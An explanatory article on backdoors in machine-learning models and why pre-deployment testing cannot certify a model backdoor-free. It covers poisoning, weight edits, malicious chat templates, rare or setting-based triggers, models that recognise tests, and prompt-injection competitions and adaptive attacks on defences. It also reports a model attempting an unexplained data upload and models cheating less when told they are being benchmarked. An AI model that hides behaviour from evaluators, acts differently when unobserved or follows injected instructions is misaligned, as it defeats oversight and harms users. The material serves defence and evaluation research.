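# Testing machine-learning models for backdoors before deployment, and why a model from outside cannot be certified backdoor-free

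## Backdoors and how they enter models

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately added and that appears only under a condition they chose. Otherwise, the model works as its users expect. Older papers and US government documents call backdoors trojans. Backdoors concern anyone who deploys a model that another party trained, or that learned from data another party collected, and few organisations train everything themselves. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, calls this reliance on public datasets and ready-made models a major weakness, because no single organisation can practically vet them all. The usual safeguard is to test a model before deploying it, but what a test can show depends heavily on where a backdoor sits and how much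 of the model the tester can examine.

### Models, weights and training

A model takes an input, such as the fields of a loan application or a question in English, and computes an output from it. According to Microsoft's account of its backdoor scanner, a language model consists of weights, which are numbers stored in large tables, and code that turns those numbers into answers. The model's architecture is the layout of the computation. A small classifier may have a few thousand weights, while the language models that companies download commonly have billions.

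Programmers write a model's code, but its weights come from training. A program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Unlike source code, the resulting weights have no line where a rule is written, whether it is the intended rule for refusing a loan or an unwanted one.

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most users start from one that is already trained. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task. A variant that needs less compute leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which the user loads alongside them. Anyone can also merge the adapter into the original weights, which leaves no separate adapter file to inspect. The public can download the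 weights of an open-weight model, but the developer usually keeps the training data private.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the problem. In the first, a bank buys a classifier that reads loan applications and returns "approve" or "refuse". A specialist firm trained it on past loans from other lenders, data the bank has never seen. In the second, a software company adopts an open-weight coding model and connects it to a coding agent, a program that lets the model read files and run commands on a developer's computer. The company chose a version that a stranger had edited and uploaded again, because it refuses fewer requests than the original. In both cases, the supplier is whoever trained or altered the model, and the buyer is whoever must decide whether to deploy it, even if the model is free.

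### Triggers, payloads and success rates

The trigger is the input, or the property of an input or its setting, that activates a backdoor. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present. In the bank's classifier, the trigger might be an unusual but permissible combination of values in an application, and the payload might be approval of that application.

A little notation makes the attacker's aim exact. Let f be the model that honest training would have produced, g the backdoored model, and T the operation that adds the trigger to an input x. The attacker wants g(x) to agree with f(x) on nearly all ordinary inputs, and wants g(T(x)) to give the payload on nearly all of them. Each half of this aim has its own measurement:

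- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that g handles correctly.
- The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears.

If a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 applications that the classifier refuses, and the classifier then approves 970 of them, the attack success rate is 97%. The test excludes applications that the classifier approves without the trigger, because their approval does not show that the trigger worked. The bank can measure clean accuracy by itself, but it cannot measure the attack success rate because it does not know the trigger.

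A trigger can also be an ordinary object, a concept or the setting in which a model runs, rather than a fixed string or a patch of pixels. Reese and colleagues describe image classifiers triggered by an ordinary feature of the scene, such as a red car, so the attacker never alters the picture. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* discusses triggers that are concepts, which a model has to recognise from many small cues. These are harder to train, but a defender can't find them by searching text for a suspicious phrase. Reese and colleagues also recount a proof of concept in which an agent ran its payload only after inferring that no human was supervising it.

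### Points of entry

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that a model learns behaviour the poisoner wants. The poisoner needs no access to the model, because ordinary training picks up planted patterns in the same way as genuine ones. Reese and colleagues call this the most common method in the research literature. Poisoning can affect language models at several stages, from the first training on web text to later fine-tuning and the collection of human ratings. Some poisoned examples have correct labels and look normal to a person who checks them. A supplier can therefore deliver a backdoor without knowing it. For example, the firm that trained the bank's classifier may have bought its loan records from someone else.

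An attacker who can change a model's weights doesn't need the supplier's data to plant a backdoor. That attacker could be the supplier, an employee, an intruder on a hosting platform, or a stranger who edits an open-weight model and uploads the result. Reese and colleagues cite research by the security company Wiz, which found weaknesses in the model-sharing site Hugging Face that could have let an intruder begin altering other people's models. The attacker may fine-tune the model on poisoned examples or edit the weights directly. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports a November 2026 study in which AI agents edited the weights without any training data. For coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, name poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways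 an attacker can get malicious code to run.

An attacker can also change the architecture without altering the data or weights, for instance by replacing one of the standard mathematical functions inside the network. Reese and colleagues regard this as less common. Attackers can also tamper with code distributed with a model, such as a language model's chat template, a small program that assembles the conversation into the text the model reads. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes templates that add instructions which never appear in the user's chat window. A buyer who examined only the weights would miss these instructions.

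### A demonstration on a coding model

In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery built almost exactly the model that the software company in the example might download. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* is named after "abliteration", a popular edit that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests, but its argument applies to any open model whose weights someone has edited. For less than $50, the team trained an adapter for an open model with about seven billion weights, merged it into the model, and ran the result through a commercial coding agent. The model took the correct action on all 50 ordinary prompts and the attacker's action on all 50 prompts that contained the trigger.

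Both rates come from the team's own small test, with a trigger it chose. They show that a backdoored coding model is cheap to make and can pass for a sound one on ordinary tasks. They don't measure how many such models are in circulation. ProjectDiscovery also says that almost nothing a company runs today would detect this kind of backdoor, but the perfect clean score supports that claim only for tests made up of ordinary tasks.

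In *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, the security writer Schneier (2026) took the demonstration as a sign that AI systems are open to all the supply-chain attacks that affect other software. This seems right about how backdoors are delivered. The comparison is weaker for inspection, because a reviewer can read a program's source code, but a model's weights have no readable equivalent.

### Faults and attacks that resemble backdoors

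An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. The attacker finds it after training, and can do so even if nobody has tampered with the model. From the outside, an adversarial example and a backdoor can look the same. If a small patch on an image changes the classifier's answer, the cause may be a planted trigger or a weakness that nobody planted. The TrojAI testers had to build their sample models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable, so that detectors would not mistake one for the other. The two differ in how the model came to have the weakness, but the distinction is not always clear, because an attacker can take an adversarial pattern and train it into a model as a trigger.

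A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model past its safety training by exploiting a gap the developer failed to close, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that an attacker put there. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that combines the two by corrupting the human ratings used in safety training, so that a secret phrase works as a universal jailbreak.

Detectors in the TrojAI programme often reported ordinary bugs as trojans. For example, a badly trained classifier may repeatedly get one category wrong although nobody intended it. Models can also learn exploitable shortcuts from their data without any attacker planting them.

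Malware in a model file, unlike a backdoor in the weights, is conventional program code, which may run as soon as someone loads the model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays a finding by the security firm JFrog from 24 November that the files of a supposed language model on Hugging Face held a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Microsoft treats conventional malware scanning as the first line of defence against this. Such scanning does not help with a backdoor in the weights, because there is no foreign code to find and the model computes the harmful output in the same way as any other output.

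### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a developer trains a model to give a peculiar fixed reply to a secret phrase, so as to prove later that a copy was stolen, and does not tell buyers. The behaviour is deliberate, hidden and conditional, so it is a backdoor, even though the reply harms nobody. Reese and colleagues include malice in their summary definition of a trojan, but they also use the phrase "benign backdoor" for a defence in which a secret prompt triggers safe answers. A definition that does not require malice suits a tester better, because an ownership mark and an attack can use the same mechanism, and a tester cannot determine the motive from the weights. If the developer discloses the mark and the phrase to a buyer, the behaviour becomes a documented feature that the buyer can check, and is no longer a backdoor for that buyer.

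A model that answers worse on one political subject is harder to classify. Banerjee, writing on attacks against the integrity of AI systems, distinguishes systematic ideological bias from basic backdoors and from secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves someone's interests. The same poor answers could come from unintentionally lopsided training data, from a content policy that the developer announced, or from someone secretly training the model to fail on that subject. Only the last is a backdoor, with the subject itself as the trigger. A tester who sees only the answers cannot tell these causes apart, but can find the fault, since any reasonable set of questions on politics would touch the subject. A narrower trigger would be harder to find, but the attacker could no longer pass the backdoor off as bias.

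The poisoned chat templates also don't fit the definition neatly. Some of them activate on a trigger phrase, so the delivered package has a backdoor even though nobody altered the weights. "Weight-level backdoor" is a useful name for backdoor behaviour stored in the learned weights, where neither a malware scanner nor someone reading the template can find it.

### What the buyer can see

Buyers differ greatly in how much of a model they can examine. Each level of access in the table includes the levels above it.

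| The buyer has | The buyer can |
|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box access) | Choose inputs and record outputs |
| Weights and architecture (white-box access) | Read the numbers, follow the computation inside the model, compare it with related models, retrain it |
| Weights and training data | Search the examples for signs of poisoning, train a second model for comparison |
| The whole training run | Check the training code, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and repeat parts of the training |

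The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that users can reach only through its developer's own interface, so they can only query it. The bank is in this position if its supplier hosts the classifier, though it can negotiate for more access. The software company has the edited model's weights and can download the original for comparison, but it has neither the examples used for the edit nor any record of how the stranger made it.

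TrojAI concentrated on buyers who have a model's weights but not its training data, because organisations that take models from vendors or public repositories often have little or no view of the training. Access also determines which tools are available. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files and does not work through a query interface. Reese and colleagues point out that even a developer training in-house cannot validate every sample, because modern systems need so much data.

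### Incidents outside research

In January 2026 Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". Most publicly disclosed cases were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. PoisonGPT, which commentators sometimes cite as a real attack, was a demonstration in which researchers offered a tampered model under a name easily confused with a trusted one. Researchers who tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. There was one report of insider sabotage, at ByteDance, where an intern allegedly altered code to interfere with model training, but little about that case is public.

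An incident in October 2026 looked more like a real backdoor. Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, announced that one of Alibaba's Qwen models had tried to send data to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing during a security test (Reuters, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, and the model had just ruled out using any tools in its written reasoning. Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the attempt. Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reported that the model had been downloaded more than three million times and that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October.

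Cohere could not tell whether the attempted upload was intentional or left over from training. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 and that a re-run of the same prompt produced a normal answer. It also cites researchers who think a training quirk is more likely than espionage. Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (12 November 2026) reviews the evidence, including a follow-up by the security firm Check Point, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The evidence lacks two elements of a backdoor, a condition that reliably triggers the behaviour and any sign that a person planted it. The normal answer on the re-run counts against a simple trigger in the prompt, but it does not rule out a trigger in the setting or one that works only rarely.

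Attackers used triggers against real users in November. Düzgün reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, carried out for the security project Malspark, found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two had a Windows remote-access program attached to the end of the model file, in a region that loading software never reads. The other three had chat templates that respond to a trigger phrase by inserting a false instruction for a coding agent. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that another distributor, Ollama, still offered one of the files, with an identical digital fingerprint.

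None of this was a backdoor in the learned weights, and Malspark's tool can rebuild a clean file from each infected one without changing them. The tool detects suspicious templates and hidden bytes. A backdoor in the weights involves neither, so the scan would not find one in the other three million repositories.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a model's weights outside research and demonstrations. It is doubtful how much this should reassure a buyer. Banerjee observes that, in general, nobody hears about the most successful sabotage, and that victims are reluctant to publicise it. A backdoor in a model's weights would be an extreme case, since there is no incident to report until someone uses the trigger.

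## What ordinary quality assurance can show

A buyer who cannot count on hearing about past attacks has to rely on tests. Most tests are quality assurance, or routine checks that a product works on its normal inputs. For a model, this means measuring clean accuracy. Whether these tests reveal anything about a backdoor depends mainly on how likely a test input is to contain the trigger.

### Accuracy, benchmark, regression and acceptance tests

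A held-out accuracy test uses examples that the developer set aside before training. If the bank's supplier set aside 10,000 past loans and the classifier gets 95% of them right, its accuracy on other loans from the same source is probably between 94.6% and 95.4%. The test supports no conclusion about loans from other sources. If someone poisoned the loan records before the supplier split them into training and held-out sets, the held-out set may also contain triggered examples that list the payload as the correct answer, and a backdoored model then scores higher for producing it.

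A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually public, with a scoring rule that lets buyers compare models. A high score shows that a coding model can handle similar tasks, provided it did not see the answers in training. When the tasks are public, an attacker can run them too, and can delay releasing a backdoored model until it scores as well as the original.

Regression tests repeat earlier inputs after each change to a model and flag answers that have become worse. They show that an update did not break the model's answers to those inputs. If the model already had a backdoor when the tester recorded the first answers, the old and new versions will give the same answers and the test will flag nothing.

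In an acceptance test, the buyer checks the model against agreed requirements, ideally on its own data and in its own systems. The bank learns more from this test than from the supplier's figures, because the supplier has never seen the test applications, which resemble the ones the classifier will receive. A pass shows that the model met the requirements on those applications, but not how it would respond to a trigger that none of them contained.

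### How much a clean run proves

Let ε be the chance that a single test input contains the trigger. Assume for now that the trigger always activates the payload and that the tester always recognises the payload. One test then misses the backdoor with probability 1 − ε, and m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. For small ε this is close to e^(−εm), so the tester needs about 3/ε tests for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor.

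| Share of test inputs with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | about 3 billion |

The attempted upload that Cohere saw in a Qwen model occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, so even a test of 100,000 similar calls could easily have missed it.

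The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures. The limit is the value of ε at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − ε)^m = 0.05 gives ε ≈ ln(20)/m, or about 3/m, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, who warned against calling an operation safe just because no patient had yet been harmed.

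By this rule, 10,000 tests without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.03%. If the bank handles 100,000 similar applications a year, that allows up to about 30 failures a year. In ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, the model answered all 50 ordinary prompts correctly, which bounds its failure rate on such prompts at about 6%, but it failed on every prompt that contained the trigger.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the trigger never occurs in the bank's past applications, the limit of 0.03% is correct for applications of that kind, even though the model still has the backdoor. The tests must also be independent. A tester who rewords each of 100 prompts 100 times has 10,000 tests, but may have little more evidence than the original 100 prompts gave.

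The payload can also be hard to recognise. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 500 mistakes in 10,000 tests. If three of these are approvals caused by a trigger, they look like the other wrong approvals, so the tester cannot tell whether any test set off the backdoor. The rule of three needs a run with no such failures, so it suits payloads that are unmistakable, such as an attempt to send files to an unknown server.

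How confident a buyer should be after a clean run also depends on what the buyer believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that prior information is especially valuable when a test has found no failures, because different supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting answers. Suppose the bank puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%. If the trigger would appear in one application in 1,000, then 10,000 clean tests cut that chance to about one in two million. If the trigger would appear in one application in a billion, the same tests cut the chance only to 0.99999%.

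An attacker can easily choose a much rarer trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^8, or about 4 × 10^37, possible sequences of eight tokens. A tester who tried a billion sequences a second would need more than 10^21 years to try them all. Long prompts help a little, since a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains almost 100,000 overlapping sequences of eight, but covering every sequence would still take about 4 × 10^32 such prompts.

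### Lower bounds for testers who can only query

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about how badly a tester can misjudge a model's risk in deployment. The theorems assume that triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs. The average loss, which measures harm from 0 to 1, differs by L between triggered and ordinary inputs. Srivastava's examples involve no attacker. In one, someone who lives where it snows all the time buys a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow.

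A passive tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs on every input without a trigger. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m the tester meets no trigger, and then the results are the same for both models. The true risks of the two models differ by at least δL. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half that gap, and a tester with no evidence either way lands on the wrong side half the time. For at least one of the models, the expected error is therefore at least

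(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose L is 1 and triggers appear in one test input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶) but in a tenth of inputs after deployment. After 10,000 tests, the expected error is still at least 0.0248, compared with a true difference in risk of 0.1. More tests barely help until their number approaches 1/ε, or one million.

An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers, and need not keep to the test distribution. To defeat this strategy, Srivastava picks the triggers with a random hash function, a rule that scatters them evenly over all possible inputs. Every input the tester might choose then has the same chance ε of being a trigger, and clean answers give no hint about where to look next. The chance of finding a trigger in m queries is at most mε, and the worst-case expected error is at least

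(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This result is weak. With the same numbers as before, it shows only that the error is at least 0.00000025, which is too small to be a concern. Scattering the triggers evenly makes them as rare in deployment as in testing, so the unsafe model does almost no extra harm. Srivastava gets a large gap between testing and deployment by using a cryptographic construction in which the deployment environment contains a secret that the tester doesn't have.

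However, an ordinary secret is enough to hide a backdoor from a tester who can only query the model. Suppose an attacker picks one of N possible strings at random as the trigger, and later puts it into a share δ of the real inputs. An adaptive tester finds it within m queries with probability at most m/N, and the passive argument then gives an error of at least (δL/4)(1 − m/N). With an eight-token trigger, N is about 4 × 10^37, so the last factor is practically 1. Srivastava's adaptive theorem doesn't cover this case because it fixes the deployment inputs without regard to the trigger. That is reasonable for a natural trigger such as snow, but an attacker knows the trigger and decides when to send it.

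The theorems describe the worst model someone could build, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. They also require the unsafe model to match the safe one perfectly on every ordinary input. A backdoor trained into real weights may slightly change the model's answers to ordinary inputs, which a tester might be able to detect.

Srivastava also considers a tester who can read the weights and has a probe, a tool that estimates from the model's internals whether an input has activated the hidden condition. The number of samples needed then depends on the probe's accuracy and the precision required of the estimate, and is no longer limited by how rare triggers are in the test data. But the calculation requires a probe of known accuracy and samples from real deployment. A buyer who has never seen the trigger has no obvious way to measure that accuracy,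 and samples of ordinary traffic contain no trigger if the attacker has not used it yet.

### Triggers that have to work in practice

A trigger can be an ordinary object rather than a random string, and test data is then often more likely to contain it. If a red car activates the backdoor in an image classifier, a few thousand street photographs will include many red cars. Many triggers also work in slightly altered forms, which increases the share of inputs that activate the backdoor. For such triggers, the tester should estimate how often the trigger's features occur in the test data, rather than count the possible strings.

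An attacker can still make the trigger rare by combining ordinary features. Suppose the backdoor activates only when a loan application has five particular features, each of which occurs independently in one application in 20. All five occur together in one application in 3.2 million, so the bank would have to test almost 10 million applications for a 95% chance of seeing one. No single feature looks strange, and an application with all five is valid.

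A trigger is useless unless it can occur when the model is in use. If the attacker depends on other people to supply it, realistic tests should eventually include it. For example, a backdoor meant to harm many ordinary users has to respond to something that many of them type, so a test on a large sample of their real requests has a fair chance of finding it.

But an attacker who can supply the input can use any trigger that is possible, however rare. The bank's attacker can apply for a loan, and someone targeting the software company can put text on a web page that the coding agent will read. The trigger may be absent from all of the buyer's past data and appear only when the attacker wants to activate the backdoor. A trigger can also depend on the setting. If a backdoor activates after a certain date, every test before that date has ε = 0, and every input afterwards contains the trigger.

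### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Engineers often predict rare failures from more frequent near-failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one in a small share of repeated attempts. They call this share, p, the query's elicitation probability.

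Researchers measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that a query elicits a given behavior from the model, for each query in a small test set. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises at the high end. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest-scoring test queries and extend it to predict the highest p in a much larger set. From 1,000 queries, for example, they can estimate the elicitation probability that only one query in 100,000 would exceed.

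The forecasts were fairly good. When the team used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for requests about dangerous substances came within a factor of ten of the true value. In the main tests of worst-query risk, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. It also usefully forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The largest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude.

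Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they note that an adversary may adapt. Their method also depends on a link between common and rare cases, which a backdoor breaks. If an attacker makes g(x) agree with f(x) on ordinary inputs, the backdoored model has the same elicitation probabilities on those inputs as a clean one, including the ten highest. The fitted line is then the same for both models, and the trigger lies far from it. If the agreement is imperfect and the payload sometimes appears on inputs similar to the trigger, extrapolation might detect it.

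Later work has made the estimates more efficient without removing this difficulty. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with outputs whose probability is between 10^−5 and 10^−9, where plain sampling requires too much compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to reliably forecast the worst risks in the remaining 70%. The set consisted of 309 queries in 25 wordings each, so the two parts were probably very similar.

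Another approach, importance sampling, tests more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) observes that this can be accurate but causes many failures during testing, which may be dangerous. A more basic problem for a tester looking for a backdoor is that choosing those inputs would require knowing a good deal about the trigger.

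### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations become less favourable if a model can tell a test from real use. Someone could train a model to misbehave only when an interaction looks real, so that the trigger is almost absent from tests and almost always present in deployment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) could make it behave during a test as it did with real users, but this requires white-box access.

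Current models can tell tests from real use to a considerable degree. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than its predecessors. Because the models were asked to make the distinction, the benchmark does not measure whether a model considers the question unprompted and acts on the answer.

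Buyers of open-weight models face the same issue. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from barely recognizing tests to nearly matching US models within a few months. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is available for download. Details of the test environment can also reveal that it is a test. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test systems had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

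Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behave well because they are being tested would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved the results if the description was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

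A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 53%, down from 57%. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

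Anthropic's audits suggest that its models' awareness of being tested is affecting their choices more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's reviewers linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

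None of these studies involved a planted backdoor, and the direction of the effect in ordinary models is a poor guide to its direction in a backdoored one, because an attacker would choose it. A buyer can make a test harder to recognise by replaying recorded requests in a copy of the real system, but a model may still be able to detect differences between the copy and live use. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions one outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

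## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

Ordinary quality assurance finds a backdoor only if the trigger happens to turn up in the test data. In adversarial testing, the tester deliberately searches for inputs that make the model fail, using the model's response to each input to choose the next. This search may need only a few hundred steps to reach a trigger that occurs in one application in a billion, provided the model's responses change a little as the search gets closer. They do for many accidental weaknesses and some backdoors.

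### Gradient search in classifiers

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the weights. An attacker who has the weights can leave them alone and change the input to raise the loss instead. For an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ that solves this problem:

maximise J(x′, y), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for every number i in the input.

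Here J is the loss, and r limits how much each number may change. In an image, the numbers are pixel values, and testers usually set r low enough that a person would hardly notice the change and the correct label stays the same.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Despite the name, it climbs the loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it arguably the most widely used and powerful attack of its type. It repeats a single step:

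x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇J(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The gradient ∇J gives the direction in which changing each number in the input raises the loss. The search moves every number by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any number that is more than r from its starting value back to a distance of r.

Suppose a simplified version of the bank's classifier uses only income and debt, each scaled between 0 and 1. It computes the score 2 × income − 3 × debt + 0.4 and approves any application with a positive score. An applicant with an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.5 scores −0.3, and the classifier correctly refuses the loan. The attacker may change each field by up to r = 0.1, in steps of α = 0.04.

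| Step | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.30 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.10 | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Approve |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Approve |

The third step would have taken the fields to 0.52 and 0.38, but the projection brought them back to the limit.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly both before and after any allowed change. For this classifier, the allowed changes can move a score by at most 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. If it gets 95 of 100 test applications right, but 20 of those have scores less than 0.5 from zero, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 75%.

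The calculation is exact only because the score is a simple sum. In a neural network the gradient varies from place to place, and a search can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss. To guard against this, Madry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each example they examined. They argued that a network that resists this search should resist a wide range of other attacks. Measured robust accuracy is still only an upper limit, because a better search might find failures that this one missed, and establishing a lower limit requires a mathematical proof.

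Robust accuracy also provides little evidence about backdoors, because a trigger need not be a small change. A sticker on a traffic sign changes a few pixels a lot, so it falls outside the region the tester searched. The tester can search a different region, for instance by allowing any change within a small patch and looking for one patch that makes the model fail on many images, but each choice of region is a guess about what the trigger looks like.

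### Red-teaming and automated prompt search

Text is harder to search than images because there are no intermediate values between two words, and a small change in wording can alter an answer unpredictably. Some methods use gradients to estimate which tokens to swap. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call these methods unreliable for language models. One well-known version makes 256,000 queries to produce a 20-token suffix. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), such suffixes are effective but unreadable, and unlike anything a user would send.

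In human red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave, read its replies and revise their attempts. Automated prompt search uses a program to do this. Often a second language model writes a prompt, receives the reply and rewrites the prompt. This method requires only black-box access, and its prompts look like ordinary text. Other programs keep the most successful prompts from each round and vary them, or train the attacking model to write prompts that score better.

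A tester can also attack an agent through the material it reads. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in an email, web page or code file, hoping an agent will follow it. The software company's coding agent could read one whenever it opened a stranger's code.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to find these attacks. Participants could insert text at one point in each of 41 scenarios. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

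For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants would probably have found more weaknesses in a longer competition. The models date from 2025, but the organisers have since held rounds with newer ones, most recently in August 2026 according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Attackers who know the defence

Developers use defences such as input filters, extra instructions and further training to make models resist such attacks. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Those rates came from tests with fixed lists of old attack prompts or weak automated searches. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

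One of these defences repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, so that the model keeps to its task. Fixed attacks beat it as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search beat it more than 95% of the time. Another runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this defence. When given full information about it, the search found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

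Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for the automated search. Later evaluations have started to include adaptive attackers routinely. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, uses an attacker that has up to ten rounds of queries and refines the attack separately for each defence.

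A supplier who plants a backdoor has an advantage over all of these attackers, because one who knows the buyer's tests can retrain the model until it passes them. Such retraining has already undermined some backdoor defences. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes defences that assume examples containing the trigger look different from clean ones inside the network. An attacker who knows of this assumption can train the model to violate it. A buyer should therefore ask how often a search finds backdoors whose makers knew how the search worked.

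### When the search finds a pattern

A tester may find a small patch that makes a classifier misread almost any traffic sign. Like an adversarial example, the patch can work even if nobody planted a backdoor in the model. Researchers call such accidental patterns natural trojans or natural backdoors.

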